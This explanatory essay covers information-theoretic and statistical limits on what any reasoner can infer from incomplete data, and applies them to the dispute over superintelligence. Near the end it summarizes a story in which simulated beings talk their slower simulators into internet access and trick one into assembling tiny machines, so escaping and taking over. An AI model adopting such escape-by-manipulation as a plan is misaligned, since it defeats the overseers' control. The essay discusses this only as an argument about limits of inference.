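# How far intelligence helps when the needed data are missing

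## What counts as missing data, and what a reasoner does with data

A doctor diagnosing an illness and a forecaster predicting next week's rain both lack some of the information that would settle the matter. Probability theory, information theory and the study of scientific inference bear on how much better a more capable reasoner would do with the same incomplete information. The answer affects estimates of the abilities of a superintelligence, a hypothetical reasoner far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cognitive advantage here means what a more capable reasoner achieves beyond a less capable one with the same data and means of action.

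### One faulty site among 1,024

Suppose an engineer has to find the one faulty site in a cable network of 1,024. Her instrument can test any group of sites at once, but it shows only whether the group contains the fault. If she tests the sites one at a time, she needs about 512 tests on average. If she tests half of the sites, keeps the half that contains the fault and repeats, she needs ten. Thinking of halving therefore gives her a cognitive advantage of about 500 tests over an engineer who checks each site in turn. Even a genius with the same instrument could not guarantee finding the fault in nine tests, because nine yes-or-no answers can come out in only 512 different ways, so at least two of the 1,024 sites would share the same answers.

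This count is in bits, where one bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the paper that founded information theory, credits the word to J. W. Tukey. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so identifying one of the 1,024 sites takes ten. A lecture at the University of Liège gives a smaller example, in which six yes-or-no questions identify any one of 64 numbers and the answers, written as ones and zeros, spell the number in binary (101010 for 42). According to *twenty questions*, a web page on the parlour game, identifying a word in a fairly large English dictionary takes about 19 bits, so twenty good questions are enough.

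"Equally likely" describes the engineer's knowledge, since the fault is at one definite site. In *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace held that probability depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge. He calculated it by breaking a question into cases about which we are equally undecided, then dividing the number of favourable cases by the total number of cases. An engineer who knows nothing about the network therefore gives each site a probability of 1/1,024. These starting values are her prior, the probabilities a reasoner gives to the possibilities before seeing the data.

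A colleague who has read the maintenance records may have a different prior. Suppose he knows that half of all past faults occurred at sixteen old sites. He gives each of those sixteen a probability of 1/32 and each of the other 1,008 a probability of 1/2,016. To compare his uncertainty with hers we need a measure that also works for unequal probabilities, and Shannon supplied one under the name of entropy:

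H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the possibilities. Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain. For N possibilities, it is greatest when all are equally probable, and then it equals log₂ N. The engineer's entropy is 10 bits. Her colleague's is about 8: one bit for whether the fault is at an old site, plus half of 4 bits (sixteen sites) and half of nearly 10 bits (1,008 sites). He first tests the sixteen old sites together, then needs four more tests if the fault is there and up to ten more if it is not. He averages about eight tests, two fewer than the engineer, because of knowledge he brought to the task.

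An observation can also make a reasoner less certain. If the sixteen old sites turn out to be sound, the colleague's entropy rises from 8 bits to almost 10, because he has ruled out the most likely sites. If the fault is among them, it drops to 4. The average over the two outcomes is 7 bits, one less than he started with. Shannon proved in general that knowing one quantity never increases, on average, the uncertainty about another.

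So far the instrument has made no mistakes. Suppose now that one reading in a hundred is wrong, and that it reads "yes" for a group of 512 sites. The engineer can no longer discard the other half. What she can do is reweigh every site by Bayes' rule:

P(site | reading) = P(reading | site) × P(site) / P(reading)

A site's new probability is its old probability multiplied by how probable the reading would be if that site were the correct one, then divided by how probable the reading was overall. If all sites start out equally probable, each site inside the group rises from 1/1,024 to about 1/517, and each site outside falls to 1/51,200. Later readings can still make a site outside the group more probable than those inside.

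Shannon calculated how much information gets through in the same case for a telegraph-like channel that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. The channel delivers 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. This leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per symbol about what was sent. By the same arithmetic, each of the engineer's readings carries at most 0.919 bits, so ten of them cannot supply the 10 bits she needs. An instrument that is right half of the time would provide no information, even though half of its readings would be correct, because a coin toss would be right just as often.

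The quantity in this calculation now goes by the name of mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. It equals the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy after it:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The measure is also symmetrical. The reading gives as much information about the fault's location as the location gives about the reading, so Shannon describes the measure as, in a sense, the number of bits common to the two.

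### Four ways in which data can be missing

The engineer lacked ten bits and had an instrument that could supply them. Reasoners are often worse placed than that, and occasionally better.

Sometimes the needed data have already been recorded, but nobody has worked out what they show. Astronomers had recorded comets in 1531, 1607 and 1682 before Edmond Halley recognised them as the same comet returning. He predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. In Laplace's account, Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed the comet's path and, after "immense calculations", put its closest approach to the Sun at about the beginning of April 1759. Neither man needed another sighting to make his prediction.

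Other missing data could be measured but haven't been. Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that weather forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary. Another weather station or balloon would supply some of the missing data. A better reasoner may see sooner where the station should go, but somebody still has to install it.

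Some missing data are impossible to get. If a fire destroys the only copy of a ship's log, whatever left no other trace is lost. Other details are too fine for any instrument to measure. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, distinguish uncertainty that better measurement could reduce from uncertainty that nothing could remove, such as the uncertainty at atomic scale that follows from Heisenberg's principle in quantum physics. And some facts do not seem to be settled yet, such as how an undecided voter will vote next year. Laplace would have rejected this example, because he held that the present state of the universe fixes the next one and that "chance" is only a word for our ignorance. On his view, the data that determine her vote already exist, but nobody can get them. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the world is deterministic, but they argue that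 even if it is, approximate measurements would not be enough to predict a system in which small errors grow quickly.

Finally, someone may be hiding the data. The University of Liège lecture includes a game in which a submarine occupies one square of an eight-by-eight grid. Suppose the player may try only one square at a time. A hit on the first try gives 6 bits, but 63 times out of 64 the player misses and gains about 0.02 bits, so the first shot yields roughly 0.12 bits on average. Asking which half of the grid holds the submarine would yield 1 bit, but the rules forbid that question however well the player reasons.

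A hider can also anticipate the search. Suppose a saboteur caused the fault and knows that the engineer's colleague always starts with the sixteen old sites. The saboteur picks one of the other sites, and the colleague may now need eleven tests. The engineer, who treats all the sites alike and halves the remaining possibilities with each test, needs ten wherever the fault is. *twenty questions* recommends her assumption for play against an unhelpful opponent and calls it a minimax assumption, one that makes the worst case as mild as possible. The maintenance records saved two tests when the fault came from ordinary wear, but relying on them against a saboteur can add one.

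Data can move between these cases over time. Somebody could measure the data in a blood sample while it is in a hospital freezer, but not after a technician throws the sample away.

### Observation-limited and computation-limited tasks

After nine error-free halvings, the engineer has two sites left, each with a probability of one half. More thinking won't change those probabilities, but a tenth test would settle the matter in a minute. Her task is now observation-limited, meaning that a lack of observations holds performance back and more thinking adds little. Clairaut's task was closer to computation-limited, meaning that everything needed is already available and only the work of using it holds performance back. He had the law of gravity and the old sightings but not the finished calculation. Both terms are shorthand adopted here and are not established.

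Entropy alone does not distinguish missing data from implications a reasoner has not yet worked out. Shannon considers a machine that computes the successive digits of π. The sequence involves no chance, so its entropy is zero, and no channel is needed to send it because a second machine at the far end could compute the same digits. He concedes that building the second machine may be impractical, in which case an engineer may treat the digits as random. For someone who cannot do the calculation, the thousandth digit of π is as uncertain as the roll of a ten-sided die. Shannon's entropy does not measure the work of deducing what one's data already imply, and much of the difference between a strong and a weak reasoner lies in that work.

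In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew, for a single instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and was vast enough to analyse all of this. "For it, nothing would be uncertain", he wrote, and the future would be as present to its eyes as the past. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) separates this intellect's powers into three. Computational omniscience is the ability to work out any later state from any starting state, arbitrarily fast. Observational omniscience is knowledge of the true starting state. Dynamical omniscience is knowledge of the true law by which the system changes.

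Knowledge of the governing law does not fit neatly under either data or intelligence. A reasoner who lacks the law may be able to infer it from data already in hand, as Halley inferred the comet's return, or may need observations that nobody has made. Even a small error in the law can make a forecast badly wrong. Frigg and colleagues simulated a fish population under the right law and a slightly wrong one, starting both from the same set of initial states. The wrong law's error over one week never exceeded 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, but after eight weeks the two laws gave probabilities that barely overlapped. A forecaster using the wrong law would have been confidently mistaken, even with unlimited computing power.

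Most practical tasks are limited by both data and reasoning. Sotala lists uncertain data, uncertain models and limited computing time as joint limits on any long-term prediction. A rough test of which limit dominates is whether another month of thought or another observation would improve the answer more. Even when observations are the main limit, a better reasoner may have an advantage if it can choose which observations to make. The two engineers were both short of data and had the same instrument, but one needed 512 tests and the other needed ten because they chose their tests differently.

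### The dispute

Laplace's picture is a natural starting point for people who expect a lot from greater intelligence. If the world is as regular as he supposed, a sufficiently capable agent should be able to use that regularity almost anywhere. On this view, people use their data very inefficiently, a faster learner would need far less, and a capable agent would go and get what is missing. Sotala names Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as writers who argue that a fast leap in machine intelligence is possible. Sotala's own point is that prediction can have real limits even if humans are far from reaching them.

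Those who expect less from intelligence reply that Laplace gave his intellect all the data from the start. No intelligence can find a pattern that the data do not contain. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample headroom (the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance), but argue that others have a low ceiling, so even a superintelligence could not do them well. According to Sotala, Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) argued that extra intelligence brings only limited benefit beyond a certain point, because a reasoner in an unpredictable environment has to spend exponentially more resources evaluating possibilities. Some who expect less go further and hold that people are already close to the limit in many tasks.

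## The most that any reasoner can learn from a given set of data

Information theorists and statisticians have proved exact versions of the claim that no intelligence can find a pattern the data do not contain. These results apply to every possible reasoner because they depend only on how the data relate to what the reasoner wants to know.

### Processing adds no information

Suppose the engineer stays in her office and sends an assistant to test half of the cable network. His instrument is wrong one time in a hundred, so each reading carries 0.919 bits about the fault. He phones in the result on a bad line, and she mishears one answer in a hundred. Her record is wrong when exactly one of the two mistakes happens, which is 1.98% of the time, so it carries only 0.86 bits. No analysis of her record can recover the lost 0.06 bits.

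The general result is the data-processing inequality. Let V be the target, Y the data and V̂ whatever a reasoner concludes. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state that if the conclusion depends on the target only through the data, then

I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y)

A conclusion cannot contain more information about the target than the data behind it. The conclusion adds nothing for someone who already has the data, so the two together provide exactly I(V; Y), the same as the data alone. The conclusion by itself cannot provide more than the two together.

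The limit holds when the engineer's conclusion depends on the fault only through the data. If she has also noticed scorch marks near site 700, those count as data too. General knowledge, such as the fact that old sites fail more often, enters through her prior. The limit therefore applies to everything a reasoner brings to the task, and two people who open the same file may have different information.

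Reasoners can also choose which data to collect. Scarlett and Cevher show that when they pick each test based on earlier results, the total information is at most the sum of the information from each test. Halving stays within this limit, because an error-free test of half the sites gives 1 bit, while a test of a single site gives about 0.011 bits.

Like Shannon's entropy, the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to reach a conclusion. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith studies how much a computer program reveals about a secret. He acknowledges that an attacker may be unable to work out efficiently what the program's output implies, but he deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can. Other researchers have proposed measures that count only the information a reasoner with limited computing power can extract.

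### The error that remains for the best possible predictor

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same cough, and a blood marker is high in 400 of them, medium in 200 and low in 400. Bacteria cause the cough in 380 of the patients with a high reading, 120 of those with a medium reading and 40 of those with a low one. A virus causes the rest. A doctor who has only the marker should diagnose the more likely cause for each reading, which is bacteria if it is high or medium and a virus if it is low. She will be wrong about 20 + 80 + 40 = 140 patients, or 14%. No other rule based only on the marker does better, because the marker can't distinguish between patients with the same reading.

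This 14% is the irreducible error, the error that remains for the best possible predictor given the available data. Statisticians usually call it the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula

Irreducible error = average over x of [1 − max p(c | x)]

where x is what the reasoner observes, c runs over the possible answers, and the maximum picks out the likeliest answer for that x.

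A less careful doctor might diagnose bacteria only when the marker is high. He would be wrong about 180 patients, so perfect reasoning would lower his error rate by four percentage points. Suppose a second blood test sorts the middling group well enough that the best guess is wrong for only 20 of those 200 patients. The irreducible error then falls by six points, from 14% to 8%. The error is irreducible only for a given set of measurements, and a new measurement can reduce it.

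*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) recommends estimating the best achievable performance because the estimate helps distinguish a weak model from a hard task. But the plain error rate can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, a doctor who ignores all test results and tells everybody they are healthy is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The balanced error rate averages the doctor's error rates among the sick (100%) and the healthy (0%), which gives 50%, the same as deciding by coin toss.

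Someone who controls the data can also raise the irreducible error on purpose. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples* describes a defender who does this by altering data so that models trained on it perform worse. A cleverer model won't help if the alteration has destroyed the relation between the data and the answers.

### Three bits about 1,024 sites

The data-processing inequality limits the information in a conclusion without giving a figure for how often the conclusion is right. Robert Fano derived an inequality in the early 1950s that does. For M equally likely possibilities,

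P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(V; V̂) + 1) / log₂ M

If the engineer's data carry 3 bits about which of the 1,024 sites is faulty, she will name the wrong site at least 60% of the time (1 − 4/10).

To see why, imagine that she names a site and a colleague who knows the answer corrects her. He first tells her whether she was right, which takes at most one bit. If she was wrong, he also tells her which of the other 1,023 sites it was, which takes just under ten bits. On average he supplies at most 1 + 10 × P(error) bits, where P(error) is the probability that she is wrong. She started with 10 bits of uncertainty and her data removed 3, so he has to supply at least 7. P(error) must therefore be at least (7 − 1)/10, or 60%. Without rounding the bit counts up to 1 and 10, the minimum is 60.3%.

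The minimum error is lower when the question is easier. Suppose the sites are in 64 cabinets of sixteen sites each, and the engineer only has to name the right cabinet. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for answers that need only be close, in which log₂ 64 replaces log₂ 1,024. With the same 3 bits, the error is at least 1 − 4/6, or one third.

The inequality gives a minimum, and the true error may be well above it. For example, ten readings from the instrument that is wrong one time in a hundred leave at least 0.81 bits of uncertainty, from which the unrounded inequality gives an error rate of at least 5%. Halving with this instrument finds the right site only if all ten readings are correct, so it fails 9.6% of the time. No choice of ten tests does better. Whichever site is faulty, any particular run of ten readings has a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. There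 are 1,024 possible runs, and the engineer names one site for each, so her average success over the 1,024 sites cannot exceed 90.4%. No strategy using ten readings from this instrument can therefore achieve the 5% error rate.

The gap is much wider for some kinds of data. Compare three instruments, each of which supplies 3 bits about the fault:

| What the instrument does | Chance that the best first guess is right | Further error-free tests needed, on average |
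|---|---|---|
| Always narrows the fault to 128 sites | 0.8% | 7 |
| Names the faulty site 30% of the time and otherwise stays blank | 30% | 7 |
| Always names a site, which is correct 39.7% of the time | 40% | about 7 |

The third instrument reaches Fano's limit if its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other sites. The instruments are about equally useful to an engineer who can keep testing until she finds the fault, since each saves her three tests out of ten. If she has to dig up one site today, the third instrument gives her about fifty times the chance of finding the fault that the first does.

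In computer security, a thief may get only one try at a password, and Smith pointed out that a program that leaks less information on average can still make a secret easier to guess in one try. He compared two programs that handle a secret 16-bit number. One prints the secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1, while the other always prints the secret's last three binary digits. The first leaks 2.17 bits on average and the second leaks 3, so the second is worse by Shannon's measure. But an attacker who sees the output can guess the secret in one try at least one time in eight with the first program, compared with one time in 8,192 with the second.

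Smith instead measures uncertainty by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the best single guess is correct. By this measure the instrument that narrows the field still supplies 3 bits, but the other two supply 8.3 and 8.7. The number of Shannon bits is therefore a poor guide to how well the best reasoner could do in one guess.

### Quantities that more data of the same kind would not reveal

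The engineer could always have repeated her tests, but in other tasks a reasoner could collect the same kind of observations forever without learning the answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it.

Suppose two flats share one electricity meter, which shows that together they use 20 kilowatt-hours a day on average. The first flat may use 12 and the second 8, or they may use 5 and 15. Ten more years of readings would measure the total more precisely but leave the division just as uncertain. A reasoner can infer from the average only that each flat uses between 0 and 20, and greater intelligence would not narrow that range without other information, such as when one of the tenants was on holiday.

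*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, classes such cases as "data-limited" questions, along with those where the evidence has been lost. Many histories could have produced the same evidence. According to the essay, a superintelligence could infer more from traces than people can, but it could not infer things of which no trace remains.

Surveys have the same problem when some people do not answer. Suppose 80% of a population would respond to a survey, and 60% of those respondents would say yes. They contribute 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percentage points, to the true share of yes. The remaining 20% of the population might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share lies somewhere between 48% and 68%. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derived the general form of these bounds:

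P(yes | answered) × P(answered) ≤ P(yes) ≤ P(yes | answered) × P(answered) + P(did not answer)

The width of the range equals the share who did not answer. Interviewing a million people instead of a thousand would measure the 60% and the 20% more accurately but would leave the range 20 points wide. No analyst, however able, could narrow the range using only these answers.

For real polls, the range of values consistent with the data can run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) examined a New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 registered voters from the summer of 2024. The pollsters had tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, so about 1.4% responded. Among respondents who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 2.5 points, which covers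 only chance error from sampling. Dominitz and Manski's margin also covers the largest error that non-response could cause. With no assumptions about the 98.6% of voters who didn't respond, their estimate is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

Pollsters commonly weight their respondents to match the population's mix of ages, sexes and so on. Dominitz and Manski argue that weighting does not help at all if nothing is known about how non-respondents vote. The young people who answered may vote differently from those who didn't, and weighting cannot reveal the difference.

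### What assumptions add

No pollster believes that the missing 98.6% might all vote for one candidate. Dominitz and Manski recalculate the poll's margin of error under more realistic assumptions. If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents support Trump, the margin falls from 49.3 points to 19.7. If support for Trump is lower among non-respondents than among respondents, but by no more than ten points, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. The poll had seemed to put Trump well ahead, but with this second assumption it is consistent with a slight lead for either candidate.

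In the survey with 20% non-response, assuming that non-respondents hold the same views as respondents would narrow the range of 48% to 68% to a single figure, 60%. The survey data cannot be used to test this assumption, because the recorded answers would be the same whatever share of the non-respondents would have said yes. A physicist is in a similar position when rival theories fit the same video equally well.

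Manski points out that the data can contradict some other assumptions. For example, they would refute the assumption that 75% of the whole population would say yes, because 75% is outside the range. But they can never contradict an assumption purely about the missing answers. He sums up the trade-off as the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

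A better reasoner can still gain a lot here by noticing an assumption that is both strong and easy to defend. Suppose two interviewers carried out the survey, and the survey office divided the households between them at random. Each got answers from 80% of their households, but 50% of the first interviewer's respondents said yes and 70% of the second's did. The first interviewer's results put the true share between 40% and 60%, and the second's put it between 56% and 76%. Because of the random assignment, the two sets of households should have the same true share, apart from sampling error. If the interviewers did not influence the answers, that share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 56% and 60%. An analyst who overlooked the random assignment and pooled the results would get a range of 20 points instead of four.

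The data can also show that this assumption is false. If the interviewers had recorded 40% and 80%, their ranges would have been 32% to 52% and 64% to 84%. These don't overlap, so either the lottery was unfair or the interviewers had affected the answers. The assumption could still be false if the ranges overlapped.

Records that an analyst had ignored can help in a similar way. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) studies customer-service ratings, which many customers never give. If ratings run from 1 to 5 and half are missing, the average rating can only be narrowed to a range two points wide, even with unlimited customers. But the company usually has a transcript of each conversation, which a language model can score for signs of satisfaction.

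A simplified case shows how the scores help, even when they are often wrong. Suppose every customer is either satisfied or not. Among those who left a rating, the model gives a high score to 90% of satisfied customers and 20% of dissatisfied ones. Among those who left no rating, it gives a high score to 55%. If the model behaves the same way with both groups, then the share s of satisfied customers among the silent ones must obey

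0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.55

which gives s = 50%. With five possible ratings and only a rough score, many mixtures of ratings would fit, and the result is a range instead of a single figure.

For this calculation, Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that, among customers with the same true rating, the model's score is unrelated to whether they left a rating. In tests that combined real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, their ranges were about 89% narrower than ranges that ignored the transcripts. They also found that, after accounting for the actual rating, the scores did little or nothing to predict who would leave one. They could check this only because they had the ratings, which a company lacks for its silent customers.

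These examples give some support to both sides of the wider dispute. The information that narrowed the ranges was already in the records, and a weaker analyst could easily have missed it. But the analyst also had to rely on some fact about how the records were produced, which the answers could not establish. A reasoner who has studied thousands of earlier surveys may well make better assumptions about non-respondents than a beginner. Much of that skill comes from data about other surveys, including cases where an election later showed how far off the polls had been, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is due to intelligence.

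### Predictive efficiency

Fields also differ in how much a forecaster must keep track of to predict slightly better. A proposal called predictive efficiency uses this difference to explain why extra intelligence helps more in some fields than in others.

Let X be the data and Y the thing to forecast. Sort the possible values of X into groups, so that two values belong to the same group whenever they lead to the same probabilities for Y. A forecaster needs to know only the group, because no further detail about X would change the forecast. Let C be the entropy of the group, which is the average number of bits it takes to specify, and let E be the mutual information I(X; Y). Predictive efficiency is then

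η = E / C

It lies between 0 and 1. The group contains everything in X that helps to predict Y, and it cannot supply more bits than its own entropy.

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin 100 times, then tosses a second coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads in the first 100 tosses. Only the number of heads matters for predicting the final toss. That number has an entropy of about 4.4 bits but provides only about 0.007 bits of information about the final toss, so the efficiency, meaning the predictive information divided by the information tracked, is below 0.2%. A forecaster who counts the heads and bets on whichever side came up more often will win 54% of the time, against 50% for someone who ignores the first 100 tosses. If the second coin instead always copied the last of the 100 tosses, the forecaster would need to track only that one bit to predict the final toss with certainty,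 and the efficiency would be 100%.

According to the proposal, long-term political forecasting and archaeology may resemble the hundred tosses, with experts mastering a great deal of detail for a small gain in accuracy. This is plausible but remains a conjecture until somebody estimates E and C for these fields. The ratio also combines two different quantities. In the coin example, the expert has little advantage because E is tiny, and would have little even if counting required no memory. C estimates how much the forecaster must remember to gain that advantage.

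A gain can still be worth having when the efficiency is low. Someone who wins 54% of even-money bets earns an average of eight cents on each dollar staked, and can repeat the bet.

The larger gap in the proposal is that C leaves out how hard it is to discover the groups. Imagine that the final coin shows heads exactly when the number of heads among a particular forty of the hundred tosses is odd. A forecaster who knows the rule can predict the coin perfectly by tracking one bit, whether that number is odd, so the efficiency is 1. But there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose forty tosses out of a hundred, and knowing 39 of the right ones gives no hint about the result. A weak reasoner would think the coin was fair, while a strong one might find the rule. Differences in intelligence could matter a great deal in such a field, yet the efficiency would be the same as for a coin that copies the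 last toss.

### How far below the ceiling people are

These theorems set a limit on performance, but they don't show how far below it people are. The doctor's irreducible error of 14% was easy to calculate because the example included the true proportions. A real doctor has dozens of measurements for each patient, and nearly every combination of them is unique, so nobody knows how often each combination means bacteria. If the best doctors are wrong 18% of the time, the irreducible error might be 17%, which would leave almost no room for improvement, or 2%, which would leave a lot.

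According to *The Structure of Opacity*, even a superintelligence could not always tell in advance whether there was any structure left to find, and would often have to search for it. Failure to find a pattern is therefore weak evidence that there is none, though it becomes stronger as more capable reasoners look and fail.

Statisticians can estimate the irreducible error without knowing the true proportions. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) uses soft labels, which give a probability for each case instead of a yes or no. If the right label for a scan is a 70% chance of a tumour, the best possible guess about scans like it is wrong 30% of the time. Averaging these error rates over many scans gives the irreducible error.

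The estimate's reliability depends on where the 70% comes from. If it means that seven out of ten radiologists saw a tumour, the estimate treats their disagreement as a limit of the scan. The estimate is too high if all ten overlooked a faint mark that would have settled the question, and too low if they agree with one another but are wrong. An estimate built on human judgement is therefore least reliable when the question is whether a better reasoner would see something that people do not.

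The same paper suggests using the estimated limit to check whether a model was trained on the test answers, since that could explain a score near or above the limit. A model that had not seen the answers could also beat the estimate by finding something in the scans that the radiologists had missed. Testing the model on new patients, whose diagnoses nobody knew when it was trained, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

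## The falling apple: how much can be inferred from very few observations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, thinks that people learn far less from their data than is theoretically possible. *That Alien Message* (2008) combines a short story with his argument for this view. Its most disputed claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation.

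### The message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to change. Every second, one star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes form a message when read as ones and zeros, which stops after about seven weeks, at 4,194,304 bits.

People find structure in the message long before then. After 96 bits they can see that each run of 32 bits resembles the one before. After about five hours the message begins to repeat approximately, which suggests rows of 512 cells with 32 bits in each cell. The whole message then makes a grid of 512 by 256 cells. It looks like a picture, but neighbouring cells resemble each other more in one direction than in the other, which is odd for an ordinary flat image.

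After years of work, two explanations remain. Some scientists think the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, projected onto a flat surface. Others think it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed local rules. Ten years later a second grid begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid shows how the movements speed up or slow down, and the physicists have to revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

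The scientists also guard against theories that fit the data by accident. They show gifted students only the first 32 rows of a grid, then check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. The story can't establish this, because Yudkowsky decided what the grids contained and that the scientists would interpret them correctly. It works as a comparison, though, because a reader who believes that a planet of geniuses could interpret the grids with ten years per frame has less reason to doubt that a much faster and cleverer machine could do the same with images from a webcam.

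But the scientists have lived in a physical world and inherited centuries of science, whereas the machine may have seen nothing but the apple. Yudkowsky replies that mathematicians would have invented calculus without ever seeing a billiard ball accelerate. He points out that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it.

The humans eventually take over the senders' world, but they need more data to do it, since the grids alone leave them with an incomplete theory of the senders' physics. The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. The humans learn to signal back, talk the aliens into giving them internet access and read their physics papers. They then trick one alien into mixing vials whose contents assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the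 humans.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data can support only so much inference. One more bit, he writes, cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p of the probability, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected amount eliminated is therefore

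p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is never more than one half. If p is 90%, a 0 would eliminate 90% of the probability, but it would arrive only one time in ten, and the expected amount is 18%.

He grants two more limits. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner thinks probable.

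His argument is that these limits lie far above anything people achieve. The ideal against which he measures people is Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The method discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far. It then predicts the next bit from the weights of the survivors:

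P(next bit is 1) = weight of survivors that print 1 next / weight of survivors that print 0 or 1 next

Suppose the data are 1,000 bits that alternate between 0 and 1. A program that alternates forever might be 50 bits long. A program that stores all 1,000 bits and then prints zeros is more than 1,000 bits long. Both fit the data, but the short program has over 2⁹⁵⁰ times the weight, so the method predicts that the alternation will continue. This weighting is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

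No machine can carry out the method in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine whether a running program will ever print another bit. The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of a program by at most the length of a translator, which matters little when informative data are plentiful but could matter a lot with three frames. Yudkowsky treats the method only as a formal ideal. He would bet that even a superintelligence will never come close to it, though not at extreme odds.

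### What a webcam can resolve

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He agrees that the first few frames would convey a great deal. Two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly could reveal a solid object in three dimensions, and a third could reveal that its speed is changing. But the returns diminish quickly. Once twenty frames have shown constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds very little. Much the same happens in Yudkowsky's story from the fourth grid onwards.

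Constant acceleration also has many possible explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert the same force on everything, or objects might naturally speed up unless something stops them. To accept Newton's explanation that masses attract each other, the machine would have to suppose that something off screen is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple and that its centre is millions of times farther away than anything in view. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against attraction.

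They do attract each other, but very weakly. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal's figure is about ten times too small because he gives the same number for the acceleration as for the force. If nothing else acted on them, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and the two would meet after about 1.2 days. titotal gives a tenth of a nanometre and five days.

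His conclusion still holds after the correction. An apple takes only 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. In that time, the other apple pulls it sideways by about 3 picometres, roughly a twentieth of the radius of a hydrogen atom. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than the attraction between the apples.

The machine might instead look for the weakening of gravity with height, since under Newton's law the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. One metre up, gravity is about three parts in ten million weaker than at the ground. By the end of a one-metre drop, the apple would be about 0.05 micrometres lower than if gravity had kept its starting strength. If each pixel covers about a millimetre, this is 1/20,000 of a pixel, too little for the webcam to detect. An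 inverse-cube law would give about 0.08 micrometres, so the webcam couldn't distinguish the two laws either.

Averaging over thousands of videos would make the measurement more precise, but air drag also affects the fall. Drag increases with the square of the apple's speed, and therefore in proportion to the distance fallen. The extra gravity also increases in proportion to that distance, so the two effects change the motion in almost exactly the same way but in opposite directions, and the video shows only their sum. Over the drop, drag holds the apple back by roughly three millimetres, tens of thousands of times more than the extra gravity moves it forward. Unless the machine already knows the drag extremely precisely, it cannot identify the change in gravity from footage of this apple in this air, however long the footage is.

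titotal draws the general lesson that scientists have to isolate one variable at a time. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, he needed a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Nobody would record that experiment by accident.

### Newton, Einstein and the prior

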